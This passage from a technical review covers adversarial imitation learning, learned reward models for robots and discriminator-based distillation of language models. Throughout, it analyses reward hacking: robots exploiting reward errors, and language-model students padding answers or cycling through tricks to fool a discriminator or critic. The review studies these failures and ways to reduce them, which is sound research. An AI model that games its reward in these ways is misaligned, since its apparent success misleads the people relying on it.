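where $G$ is GAIL's usual objective, $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy is measured on the constraining sets. While the discriminator is guessing worse than chance there, it trains as in GAIL. If it does better than chance, the second term trains it to forget whatever it used to tell the early frames apart. The designer doesn't have to list the irrelevant features, as long as the early frames contain them. A shadow that appears only at the end of the owner's demonstrations would get through.

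TRAIL also reduces false negatives by ending an episode when the discriminator's score has been above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Successful behaviour then stays rare in the agent's data and common in the demonstrations. But a trick that scores well would also end the episode, leaving the discriminator with fewer examples of it.

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL with 100 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. TRAIL matched the human demonstrators on all four. GAIL with early stopping but without the constraining sets did worse on every task and failed completely at insertion, so the constraining sets helped beyond early stopping. An agent trained on the true reward, which it received only while the task was solved, learned only to lift the block. The discriminator's reward probably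 helped by guiding the agent before its first success.

In another test, the gripper was light in the demonstrations and dark for the agent, or the other way round. This made GAIL with early stopping worse at lifting, even with randomly altered images, while TRAIL did better than the demonstrators.

### What limiting the size of the reward can prove

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, a theory paper from September 2026, study adversarial imitation with two regularisers. One is a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. The other penalises the average squared reward, over a mixture of expert and agent behaviour, with strength $\alpha$. If the mixture is half and half and nothing else restricts the reward, the best reward for separating expert from agent works out as

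$$r(s,a) = \frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, this reward is always between −1 and 1, and it is 0.5 for a step that the expert takes three times as often as the agent. The two-signed reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ has no upper or lower limit.

They prove that after $K$ episodes of practice with $N$ demonstrations, the *regularised imitation gap* is at most on the order of

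$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{N}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This gap measures how far the learned reward and policy are from a balance in which changing either one alone wouldn't help it. With ten times as much of both kinds of data, the bound falls to about a tenth. Under the more usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate, it would fall only to about a third.

The squared penalty helps because a small error in the reward causes a loss of only about the square of that error. Sampling error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so its square shrinks like $1/N$. The KL penalty has a similar effect on errors in planning.

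The result holds only if both penalties stay at a fixed strength and the agent's models can represent the values it has to estimate. Zhou and colleagues stress that it concerns the regularised gap, not ordinary imitation. Earlier work shows that if the expert sometimes acts at random, halving the error of ordinary imitation can require four times as many demonstrations in the worst case.

The theorem also doesn't address irrelevant details. They note that the squared penalty limits how large the reward is, but not necessarily how smoothly it varies. If the discriminator can tell the owner and robot apart perfectly by the light, every step the robot takes earns −1, so the reward is bounded but gives the robot no guidance.

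### When partial imitation pays

Even a discriminator that makes no mistakes can keep an agent from learning all of the expert's behaviour. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023) describes *deceptive rewards*, where the agent gets enough reward for matching part of that behaviour that it stops exploring the rest.

Their example is a simplified version of stacking one block on another. An expert reaches for the first block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the second block and stays there. The agent can also drop the block, which sends it back to the start, or skip the first block and move straight to the second. A perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1 for each step that the expert also took and −1 for any other. The true reward is 1 for each step spent staying over the second block, with a penalty of 5 for going there without the first.

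| Five steps | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, grasp, lift, move over, stay | 5 | 1 |
| Go straight to the second block, then stay | 3 | −1 |
| Reach, drop, return to start, go straight to the second block, stay | −1 | −4 |

The two rewards rank these attempts in the same order, and the expert's behaviour has the highest inferred reward. But suppose the agent happens to go straight to the second block in its first episode, and then drops the first block in the next two. It then estimates the value of going straight to the second block at 0.49 and of reaching for the first at 0.13. From then on it prefers the shortcut, and has little reason to practise grasping. So better demonstrations of the same task might not help, because the agent lacks experience of the steps in between.

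The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm. An agent trained with Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned to hover near the green block without picking up the blue block it was supposed to stack there.

### Practising simpler tasks

Learning from Guided Play (LfGP) makes the agent practise those steps in between. The expert also demonstrates *auxiliary tasks*, such as reaching for a block, lifting it or opening the gripper. Training then works as follows:

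1. Give each task its own discriminator and its own policy.
2. During an episode, switch between these policies every so often. Half of the time, choose them at random, and otherwise follow one of a few handwritten sequences.
3. Store everything in one shared buffer.
4. Train every discriminator and every policy on that buffer, including the policy for the main task.

In the simplified example, the auxiliary task could be the first three steps towards lifting the block. Its discriminator gives −1 for staying over the second block, so its policy isn't rewarded for taking the shortcut. The main policy can use the auxiliary policy's experience to learn what happens after a successful lift.

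Ablett and colleagues tested this on four tasks: stacking two blocks, unstacking and restacking them, bringing a block to a marked area, and inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. LfGP reached expert performance on every task except bringing the block to the marked area, where it fell slightly short and did about as well as behavioural cloning. Discriminator-Actor-Critic did poorly on all four, although it had the same total amount of expert data.

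In one variation, the agent still learned the auxiliary tasks but practised only the main one. This did worse than any version that switched between tasks, so the auxiliary tasks helped at least partly through exploration. However, someone has to choose the auxiliary tasks and demonstrate each one separately. The agent also needs a lot of practice, whereas behavioural cloning needs none.

A later method, value-penalised auxiliary control from examples (VPACE), requires only examples of finished states, such as a grasped or stacked block (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*). Its main version has no discriminator and gives a reward of 1 to the example states and 0 to everything in the agent's buffer.

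Adding auxiliary tasks to this setup caused a new kind of error. The agent's estimates of $Q(s,a)$, the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$, became far too high in unfamiliar situations. In the simulated block tasks, the learned policies then led the agent into those situations, such as grasping both blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong one. The agent was exploiting errors in its own predictions of future reward, even though the reward for those states was 0.

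Being already finished should be worth at least as much as anything else, so VPACE penalises estimates above the average value of the example states, $Q_{\max}$, and estimates below the lowest possible return, $Q_{\min}$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},\,0)^2 + \max(Q_{\min}-Q(s,a),\,0)^2\Big]$$

With a discount of 0.99, staying in a finished state returns 100. An estimate of 130 for holding both blocks would therefore add $900\lambda$ to the loss, while an estimate of 90 would add nothing.

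VPACE consistently learned the simulated block tasks, while the version without the penalty got worse on several of them as training went on. On a physical arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. The same method without the penalty or auxiliary tasks learned neither. On other simulated tasks, the penalty made little difference overall.

When Ablett and colleagues added states from full demonstrations to the examples, peak performance fell on the two tasks they tested. They suspect reward hacking, because a state halfway through a demonstration then earns the same reward as one at the end, so an agent might stop there. They didn't test this explanation by checking whether the inferred reward rose as success fell.

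Examples of finished states also don't show how the agent should reach them. In one simulated task, a robot hand had to drive in a nail, and VPACE learned to throw the hammer at it. The throw earned a high score in the simulator but would almost certainly have damaged a real robot's surroundings.

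## Can demonstrations alone teach a reward to recognise failure?

An agent's own attempts supply plenty of failures, but only after it has failed. They also include successes, which a reward model may learn to penalise. A designer can instead create examples of failure from the demonstrations, or train a model to predict successful behaviour and score the agent's behaviour against those predictions.

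### Ranking by added noise

A clumsier version of a policy usually does worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use this to produce ranked behaviour without asking anyone to rank it. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels $\epsilon$. At each step it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own choice otherwise.
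3. Rank every rollout with less noise above every rollout with more.
4. Train a reward that agrees with these rankings.
5. Freeze the reward and train a new policy on it.

For each pair of rollouts, let $\tau_j$ be the one with less noise, and let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards along a rollout. The loss over all pairs $\mathcal P$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\log\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

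This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Rank2Reward applies to single frames. If the total reward is 3 for the less noisy rollout and 2 for the noisier one, the loss for the pair is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

A cleaning robot that acts at random bumps into furniture and leaves dirt behind, so the learned reward penalises both. The colour of the walls is the same at every noise level, so it doesn't affect the reward. Because the reward captures which changes in behaviour are improvements, rather than a standard to match, a policy can also outdo the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues tested D-REX with mediocre demonstrations on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration on all of them except Pong. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. However, these figures come from the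 best of three runs, chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

The method assumes that more noise means worse performance. If the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$ and there are many possible actions, the noisy version picks a wrong one with probability about $1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$. For $\beta = 0.8$, that is 20% without noise and 60% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. But more mistakes don't always mean less reward. Brown and colleagues found that clones without noise often got stuck in Atari games. In Breakout, a clone may never launch a new ball after losing one, so a little noise helps. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

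Noise also doesn't produce every kind of failure. Some agents trained with D-REX sat at a game's start screen and collected a stream of small rewards instead of playing. The ranked rollouts probably contained little of this behaviour, because random button presses soon start a game. Brown and colleagues had to notice the hack themselves and fix it by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing, ranked last.

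### When noise gives no guidance

Suppose the door is back in cell 5 of the corridor. One reward gives 1 for each step that ends at the door, and another gives 1 for each step that ends in cell 5. Adding noise to the expert's button presses never moves the door, so every noisy rollout has the same total under both rewards, and the ranking loss is the same too. Noise therefore can't rule out the second reward, which would send the robot past the door if someone moved the door.

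This also limits the theoretical guarantee behind D-REX. Brown and colleagues show, under some simplifying assumptions, that each randomly chosen comparison halves the set of wrong rewards that remain, so ten comparisons would rule out 99.9% of them. But they acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice, and present noise as a substitute. In the corridor, noise varies the button presses but never the door, so even a million comparisons would rule out neither reward.

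### Noise as an auxiliary loss

In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) add the same ordering to a reward that keeps training alongside the policy. They first studied SSRR, a successor to D-REX that learns a reward with AIRL, fits a curve relating that reward to the noise level, and trains a second reward to follow the curve. The shape of the curve mattered little, and even hand-picked curves worked on HalfCheetah, although scores varied a lot between runs. When they skipped the curve and trained the second reward to copy AIRL's, HalfCheetah scored between −334 and −248, far below the demonstrations. They concluded that the important part is a steep drop in reward when noise is added.

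Their auxiliary loss asks for this drop directly. Let $\pi^\epsilon$ be the current policy with noise level $\epsilon$, let $V_\theta$ be its return under the learned reward, and let $\epsilon_0$ be a chosen threshold:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\ge\epsilon_0}\big[V_\theta(\pi^\epsilon)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon<\epsilon_0}\big[V_\theta(\pi^\epsilon)\big]$$

Calculating these returns directly would be awkward. But the difference between two policies' returns equals the total *advantage* that one policy's actions have over the other's usual behaviour, and in AIRL's theory the function $f$ inside the discriminator is an estimate of this advantage. Subtracting the current policy's return from both terms therefore gives a loss that needs only rollouts:

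$$L_{\text{aux}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\ge\epsilon_0,\;\tau\sim\pi^\epsilon}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon<\epsilon_0,\;\tau\sim\pi^\epsilon}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

If $f$ adds up to 7 along the noisier rollouts and 8 along the less noisy ones, the loss is −1. Widening the gap to 3 lowers the loss to −3, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. In D-REX, the same change lowers the loss only from 0.31 to 0.05, so widening the gap further barely reduces it. In Aux-AIRL, the discriminator's ordinary loss has to limit the gap.

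The table shows the true reward in two simulated running tasks, with three runs per method.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,085 | 1,130 |
| AIRL | 1,873 ± 87 | 1,189 ± 31 |
| Aux-AIRL | 2,192 ± 103 | 1,454 ± 15 |

The auxiliary loss improved on AIRL by 17% and 22%, but this is modest evidence. AIRL alone had already beaten the HalfCheetah demonstrations by 73%, and SSRR averaged 1,917 on Hopper, well above Aux-AIRL. Both tasks reward running faster, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge is easy to extrapolate. They also don't report cases where AIRL's inferred reward rose while the true reward fell, so the gains may be unrelated to reward hacking.

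Cui and colleagues call their paper ongoing work and admit that the extra loss inherently conflicts with imitation. If the robot starts to run faster than its demonstrator, the discriminator lowers $f$ for the fast strides because they look unlike the demonstrations. The auxiliary loss raises $f$ for the same strides because noise would slow the robot down. They have no principled way to resolve this conflict.

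The conflict matters more if the robot has found an exploit. D-REX adds noise to a clone of the demonstrator, but Aux-AIRL adds it to the current policy. If the cleaning robot has learned to pull a rug over the dirt, it does so neatly in rollouts with little noise and badly in rollouts with more. The auxiliary loss then raises the reward for covering the dirt neatly, and only the discriminator can lower it.

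### Playing a success backwards

Making failures by adding noise requires a policy, but a designer can also make them by editing the videos. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes a video of a robot picking up a cup, stops it just after the grasp, and plays the last few frames in reverse, so that the robot appears to drop the cup.

Their model $R$ predicts progress from the instruction $z$ and the frames so far. For a video of $T$ frames that runs forward to frame $i$ and then back by $k$ frames, the loss is

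$$\sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac tT\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R(o_{1:i},o_{i-1},\dots,o_{i-t},z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

If a ten-frame video runs forward for six frames and back for three, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A second loss pairs each instruction with a video of some other task and sets the target to 0 for every frame.

To test the model on real mistakes, Zhang, Luo and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that the model hadn't trained on. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it, so artificial failures helped the model recognise real ones.

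Policies trained on the reward succeeded in 79% of attempts at eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate of the best alternative. On a physical two-armed robot, an hour of training raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%. During training, the agent also received a bonus for true success, which a person supplied in the physical experiments. An agent that got high scores from the progress model without succeeding would still have missed the bonus, so these results don't show how well the learned reward would work alone.

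Rewinding a demonstration video shows what it looks like when the robot undoes its own work. But every frame still comes from a successful attempt, so none shows a broken cup on the floor or dirt hidden under a rug.

### Changing the instruction, the ending or the comparison

Two general-purpose reward models, RoboReward and Robometer, use a wider range of artificial failures. Both also train on some real failures, so they don't rely on demonstrations alone. But their developers' tests of versions of these models show how much the artificial failures contribute.

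*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) pairs robot videos with new instructions that the robot did not complete. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might write "place pepper in the shelf", for which the video shows partial progress, or "clean the pot on the stove", for which it shows none. The paper also cuts videos short and keeps the original instruction. Another model checks each example against a scale from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the reward model learns to predict this score from the video and instruction.

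The table shows the average error of the paper's smaller model, in points on the five-point scale. RoboArena is the part of the benchmark made up of real robot attempts scored by people.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

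Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs artificial failures, because RoboArena covers only one kind of robot. A less favourable reading is that the artificial failures helped because the rest of the benchmark contains demonstrations altered in the same two ways, which gives a model trained on such examples an advantage there. On real attempts, the artificial failures made almost no difference. All three versions also trained on real RoboArena attempts, so the table doesn't show how a model whose only training failures were artificial would score real attempts.

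Training robots with rewards from the complete larger model raised success on two physical tasks from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%. Rewards from a person raised success on the same tasks to 75% and 90%.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, combine three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress loss trains the model to predict $t/T$ for frame $t$ of a demonstration, using ten bins instead of a single number. The success loss uses a target of 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others. For the preference loss, the model takes two videos and one instruction and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. If $q$ is the predicted probability that the first video is better, the loss is $-\log q$ when the first video is better and $-\log(1-q)$ when the second is.

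The comparisons come from three places:

- A demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction beats a video of another task, whose progress target is 0.
- A video that runs forward beats a rewound one.

Only the first kind needs real failures. Comparisons help there because nobody has to decide whether a failed attempt was 30% or 40% complete.

Demonstrations alone can teach a reward model a good deal about failure, but adding real failures teaches it more. Liang and colleagues measured how well each version of their model ordered failed, mediocre and successful videos from new scenes, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect order. The version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons made only by editing videos of successes raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. In a simulated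 test the same three versions scored 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92, so there the real failures added more than the edited videos did.

### Scoring behaviour by how predictable it is

A model of success might make examples of failure unnecessary. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, describe an earlier method, VIPER, whose reward is the likelihood of what happens next under a video prediction model. If that model $p_E$ has learned from expert videos, the reward for reaching the next frame is

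$$r_t = \log p_E(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})$$

A robot that drops the cup produces frames that the model didn't expect, so its reward falls.

But behaviour can be predictable without being useful. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot waits in the doorway at the start of each recording, and 99% of the time the next frame shows her still waiting. The robot then receives a reward of −0.01 for each step it waits and −4.6 for starting work. It could wait for more than 450 steps before its total penalty matched the penalty for starting once.

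FORM, which stands for Future Observation Reward Model, corrects for this with a second model, $p_\pi$, that learns to predict the agent's own observations:

$$r_t = \log p_E(o_{t+1}\mid o_t) - \log p_\pi(o_{t+1}\mid o_t)$$

As with the two-signed reward, the average reward over the agent's behaviour is the negative of a KL divergence, so it reaches 0 only when the agent's next frames have the same distribution as the expert's. A robot that always waits gets −0.01 per step, and a robot that starts as often as its owner gets 0. The second model has to keep training as the policy changes, much like a discriminator. The reward still measures resemblance to the owner, so a good cleaning method the owner never used can score badly.

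### Dream2Reward

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues' own method, from August 2026, predicts what should change in the next half-second and compares that with what did change. It trains only on successful robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects. It works as follows:

1. A frozen vision network turns each frame into a list of numbers, $z$.
2. A predictor takes the instruction and four frames, which span about a second, and predicts the list half a second later, $\hat z$.
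3. Subtracting the current list from $\hat z$ gives the predicted change, $v$.
4. Subtracting the current list from the one the robot actually produces gives the real change, $u$.
5. The reward compares the direction and size of $u$ and $v$.

The predictor learns by *flow matching*, a way of turning random noise into data in small steps. For a random $\eta$ and a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, training mixes $\eta$ with the true later frame $z^+$ and asks a network $F$ for the direction that leads from one to the other:

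$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|F\big((1-\tau)\eta+\tau z^+,\;\tau,\;\text{context}\big)-(z^+-\eta)\big\|^2$$

When scoring, the method always starts from the same noise, so the same frames and instruction always give the same prediction.

The direction term is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and the size term compares their lengths:

$$a = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad m = \exp\!\Big(-\Big|\log\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}\Big|\Big)$$

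The second formula amounts to dividing the shorter length by the longer one. The reward is

$$r = a\,m - 0.3\,(1-m)$$

with any value outside the range from −1 to 1 cut off. Because the first part is a product, moving the right way at the wrong speed doesn't earn full reward, and neither does moving at the right speed in the wrong direction.

Real frames give thousands of numbers, but two are enough to see how this works. Suppose the predicted change is (4, 3), which has length 5.

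| What the robot does | Real change | $a$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves correctly | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost stalls | (0.4, 0.3) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| Moves backwards | (−4, −3) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Goes twice as far | (8, 6) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A progress reward that depends only on the latest state can't detect a stall. If a robot reaches a position typical of late in the task and then stalls, the progress reward stays high, while the reward described here turns negative.

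Before training a policy, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues subtract the average reward of some earlier rollouts and divide by the standard deviation. In tasks that can end early, subtracting the average can bias the policy towards prolonging episodes or ending them early.

### Does it reduce reward hacking?

In simulation, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained policies to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs per task, using either Dream2Reward or Robo-Dopamine, a model that rewards progress. The policies trained with Dream2Reward reached nearly full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither.

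Another test, on the microwave task, checked whether a high reward meant success. It looked at the highest-scoring 20% of all saved policies under each reward. With Dream2Reward these policies always succeeded, but with Robo-Dopamine they succeeded only 0.5% of the time. This is direct evidence of reward hacking, though it covers only one task and one rival reward. Robometer was not run under the same conditions.

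A second experiment did include Robometer. Each reward model scored 100 recordings for each of four physical tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate. A critic trained on these scores then steered an existing policy towards better actions. The results cover 50 trials per task.

| Reward used | Successes out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 45 |
| Robometer | 56 |
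| Dream2Reward | 69 |

The improvement over the starting policy is clear. The lead over Robometer is 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 16 if we treat all trials as independent, so it could be due to chance. The critics learned from fixed recordings, so the robots could not search for exploits by trial and error.

The reward's accuracy on recordings is harder to judge. Dream2Reward had an AUROC of 0.95 at telling successes from failures, compared with 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, and all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A score that only recognised human-guided movement, and guessed among the policy's own attempts, would have an AUROC of

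$$\frac{200\times 1 + 34\times 0.5}{234} \approx 0.93$$

So a high figure here doesn't establish that a model recognises failure. Comparisons between versions of Dream2Reward are more useful, though they rely on the same recordings. Using only direction or only size gave 0.92, and removing the instruction gave 0.80. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues kept the trained predictor but scored how well it fitted each video, as likelihood methods do, the figure fell to 0.46. Comparing changes therefore raised the figure substantially, although it is unclear what the score was detecting.

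The predictor can also miss earlier mistakes, because it sees only about a second of the past. A robot that forgets to put food in a lunchbox may still earn full reward for closing the lid correctly. The same short memory lets the reward rise again when a robot recovers from a mistake, which Zhang, Zeng and colleagues present as a strength.

### The right movement on the wrong object

The hardest failures for these methods to recognise are those that look like success at a similar task. Adding noise to a robot that opens the middle drawer mostly makes it fumble. It hardly ever makes the robot smoothly pull the upper drawer instead, so the ranking can't teach a reward to give that mistake a low score. The D-REX and Aux-AIRL experiments used games and running robots, and didn't test for this kind of error.

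ReWiND and Robometer train on some videos that don't match the instruction, but they choose these at random from other tasks. Suppose that of every 100 mismatched videos, 99 show a different scene or kind of task, and one differs only in the object. A model that ignores which object the instruction names can get the 99 right and guess the last, for an average accuracy of 99.5%. This may be why Robometer, which trained on over a million recordings, rewarded robots for opening the wrong drawer.

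Both papers tested whether successful videos score highest with their own instructions, which is a similarly easy test. There is also some evidence from robots. Liang and colleagues report that a physical robot trained with Robometer learned to stop moving the wrong object, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward it reached 55%, and they say RoboReward often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object. They were assessing a rival's model, but the drawer experiments found the same weakness in both models. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that ReWiND didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong task. They blame slow unlearning and a limit on how far the policy could change.

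RoboReward's changed instructions suit the problem better because they keep the scene the same. With a new instruction, a video of the middle drawer opening could become a failed attempt to open the upper one. But a five-point scale can give a failure partial credit. If most of a robot's early attempts score 1 and opening the wrong drawer scores 3, training will at first make the robot open the wrong drawer more often, even if the reward model has learned its labels perfectly.

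Dream2Reward could have trouble for a different reason. Opening either drawer involves nearly the same arm movement. Suppose three numbers describe changes in the arm, the upper drawer and the middle drawer, in that order. If the predicted change is (3, 0, 1) and the robot produces (3, 1, 0), the two have the same length and a cosine of 0.9. Opening the wrong drawer then earns 0.9, compared with 1 for the right one and far less for fumbling. The predictor might even expect the upper drawer to keep opening once the robot's hand is on its handle. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that successful videos scored lower with the wrong instruction, but they didn't separately test instructions that differ only in the object.

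Ordinary demonstrations could provide that test. If someone records the robot opening each of two drawers in the same kitchen, swapping the instructions between the recordings produces two failures. These differ from the successes only in which drawer the instruction names.

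## Do the same problems arise when language models learn from demonstrations?

Language models trained on inferred rewards also learn to exploit them. The clearest reported exploit is writing responses that are far too long, which retraining the discriminator helps reduce. But an expert's style is often easier for a discriminator to detect than a correct answer, so it can reward a model for sounding like an expert even when its answer is wrong.

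### From movements to text

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is a rollout. The demonstrations are an expert's answers, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them. If the expert is a stronger model, training on its demonstrations is called *distillation*, with the stronger model as the teacher and the model being trained as the student.

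Language models usually learn from such answers through supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text. They learn to predict the expert's next token, and their mistakes can compound in the same way.

Adversarial methods let the student write its own responses, score them with a discriminator and use reinforcement learning to raise the score. Most of the methods below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

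$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Adding a constant to every reward in the group doesn't change $A_i$, so when each response gets a single score, it doesn't matter whether the scores are all positive or all negative. This removes the bias towards longer or shorter episodes that the sign of the reward can cause in robot tasks. However, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If two responses score 0.500 and 0.501, GRPO treats them almost the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. So when responses are otherwise alike, an irrelevant detail that barely changes the discriminator's score can steer training.

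### What a frozen discriminator rewards

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen discriminator with a retrained one. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model whose users can see its answers but not the probabilities it assigned to them, and their students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the discriminator to score the teacher's response to each prompt above the student's.

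For the frozen version, they trained the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained the discriminator for two passes on the fixed student's responses, froze the discriminator, and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. With their own method, GAD, which keeps retraining the discriminator, they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps.

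The frozen discriminator was probably trained on few very long student responses, since students trained only on the teacher's answers averaged about 320 tokens on the same test set. It therefore would not have learned to score rambling answers low.

GAD's responses also grew longer, though much less. The largest student's responses averaged 322 tokens before distillation and 439 after it, a third longer than its teacher's. The other four students' responses grew by 11% to 29%. For each model, Ye and colleagues reported the saved version that a GPT-4o judge scored highest among those with an acceptable response length, so a version with a severe length problem wouldn't have appeared in the main results. Human evaluators preferred GAD's answers to those of the fine-tuned and original models in most comparisons, so the improvement probably isn't just length. But the experiment is better evidence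 that retraining limits this exploit than that retraining eliminates it.

### Old tricks come back

A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Suppose the teacher ends 10% of its answers with a needless summary, and the student has learned to do so in 60%. The optimal discriminator's score for a kind of response is the logarithm of the teacher's frequency divided by the student's, plus a constant for the prompt. Ignoring that constant, answers with a summary score $\log(0.1/0.6) = -1.8$, so the student learns to drop the summaries. Once only 1% of its answers have one, a discriminator retrained on those answers gives answers with a summary $\log(0.1/0.01) = 2.3$ and other answers −0.1. Training then pushes the student to add summaries again, and it can easily overshoot the teacher's 10%.

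Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ran into this kind of cycle with their method, RARO, which trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic compares that answer with an expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer by mistake and a smaller reward for a tie. Cai and colleagues found that the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic, so they now draw half of the critic's comparisons from a buffer of all the policy's past answers.

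A model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 41.3% of a set of mathematics problems correctly with the buffer and 35.4% without it. The accuracy without the buffer was about the same as after supervised fine-tuning (35.7%). Leaving out the critic's reasoning also lowered accuracy, to 35.9%, and leaving out the tie option lowered it to 38.6%.

The full version of RARO did well for a method that never receives the true reward. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.5% on the same problems, compared with 42.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 66.2% for reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. In poetry writing, where no such program exists, a GPT-5 judge preferred RARO's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for fine-tuning. But the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated during training on poetry. The score on held-out prompts also oscillated, though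 it rose overall. Cai and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether these oscillations reflect several equally good styles or harmful instability.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tests replay on its own by adding it to GAD. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of 4,096 comparisons from about the last 16 steps. The batch stays the same size, so the discriminator gets no extra training. The student still learns only from its newest responses.

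In the example above, suppose 60% of the pooled answers have a summary. Then 30.5% of the answers in the mixed batch have one, so summaries score −1.1 and other answers 0.3, and the student isn't rewarded for bringing summaries back. This protection fades as newer answers replace the old ones. The old answers also distort the reward, because they differ from what the student writes now. Ma and colleagues' proof that replay makes the reward more accurate assumes that replay reduces noise by more than it adds distortion.

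Replay raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the judge model. It helped in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets, though these aren't independent tests because they share prompts and reference answers. In one training run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once with replay and six times without. Below chance, the discriminator scores the student's answer higher than the teacher's more often than not, which might mean the student has just found a way to fool it or has briefly improved. These effects on answer quality and stability are small, and neither is a direct measure of reward hacking. The discriminator's accuracy averaged about 90% with and without replay, so the students' answers remained easy to tell from the teacher's.

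A compromise is to retrain the discriminator only when the policy is fooling it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) does this for a model that plays chords with a person, because constant retraining made learning unstable. It updates the discriminator only if the reward $-\log(1-D)$ has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates, a condition that a steady $D$ above 0.63 would meet.

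### A reward for every token

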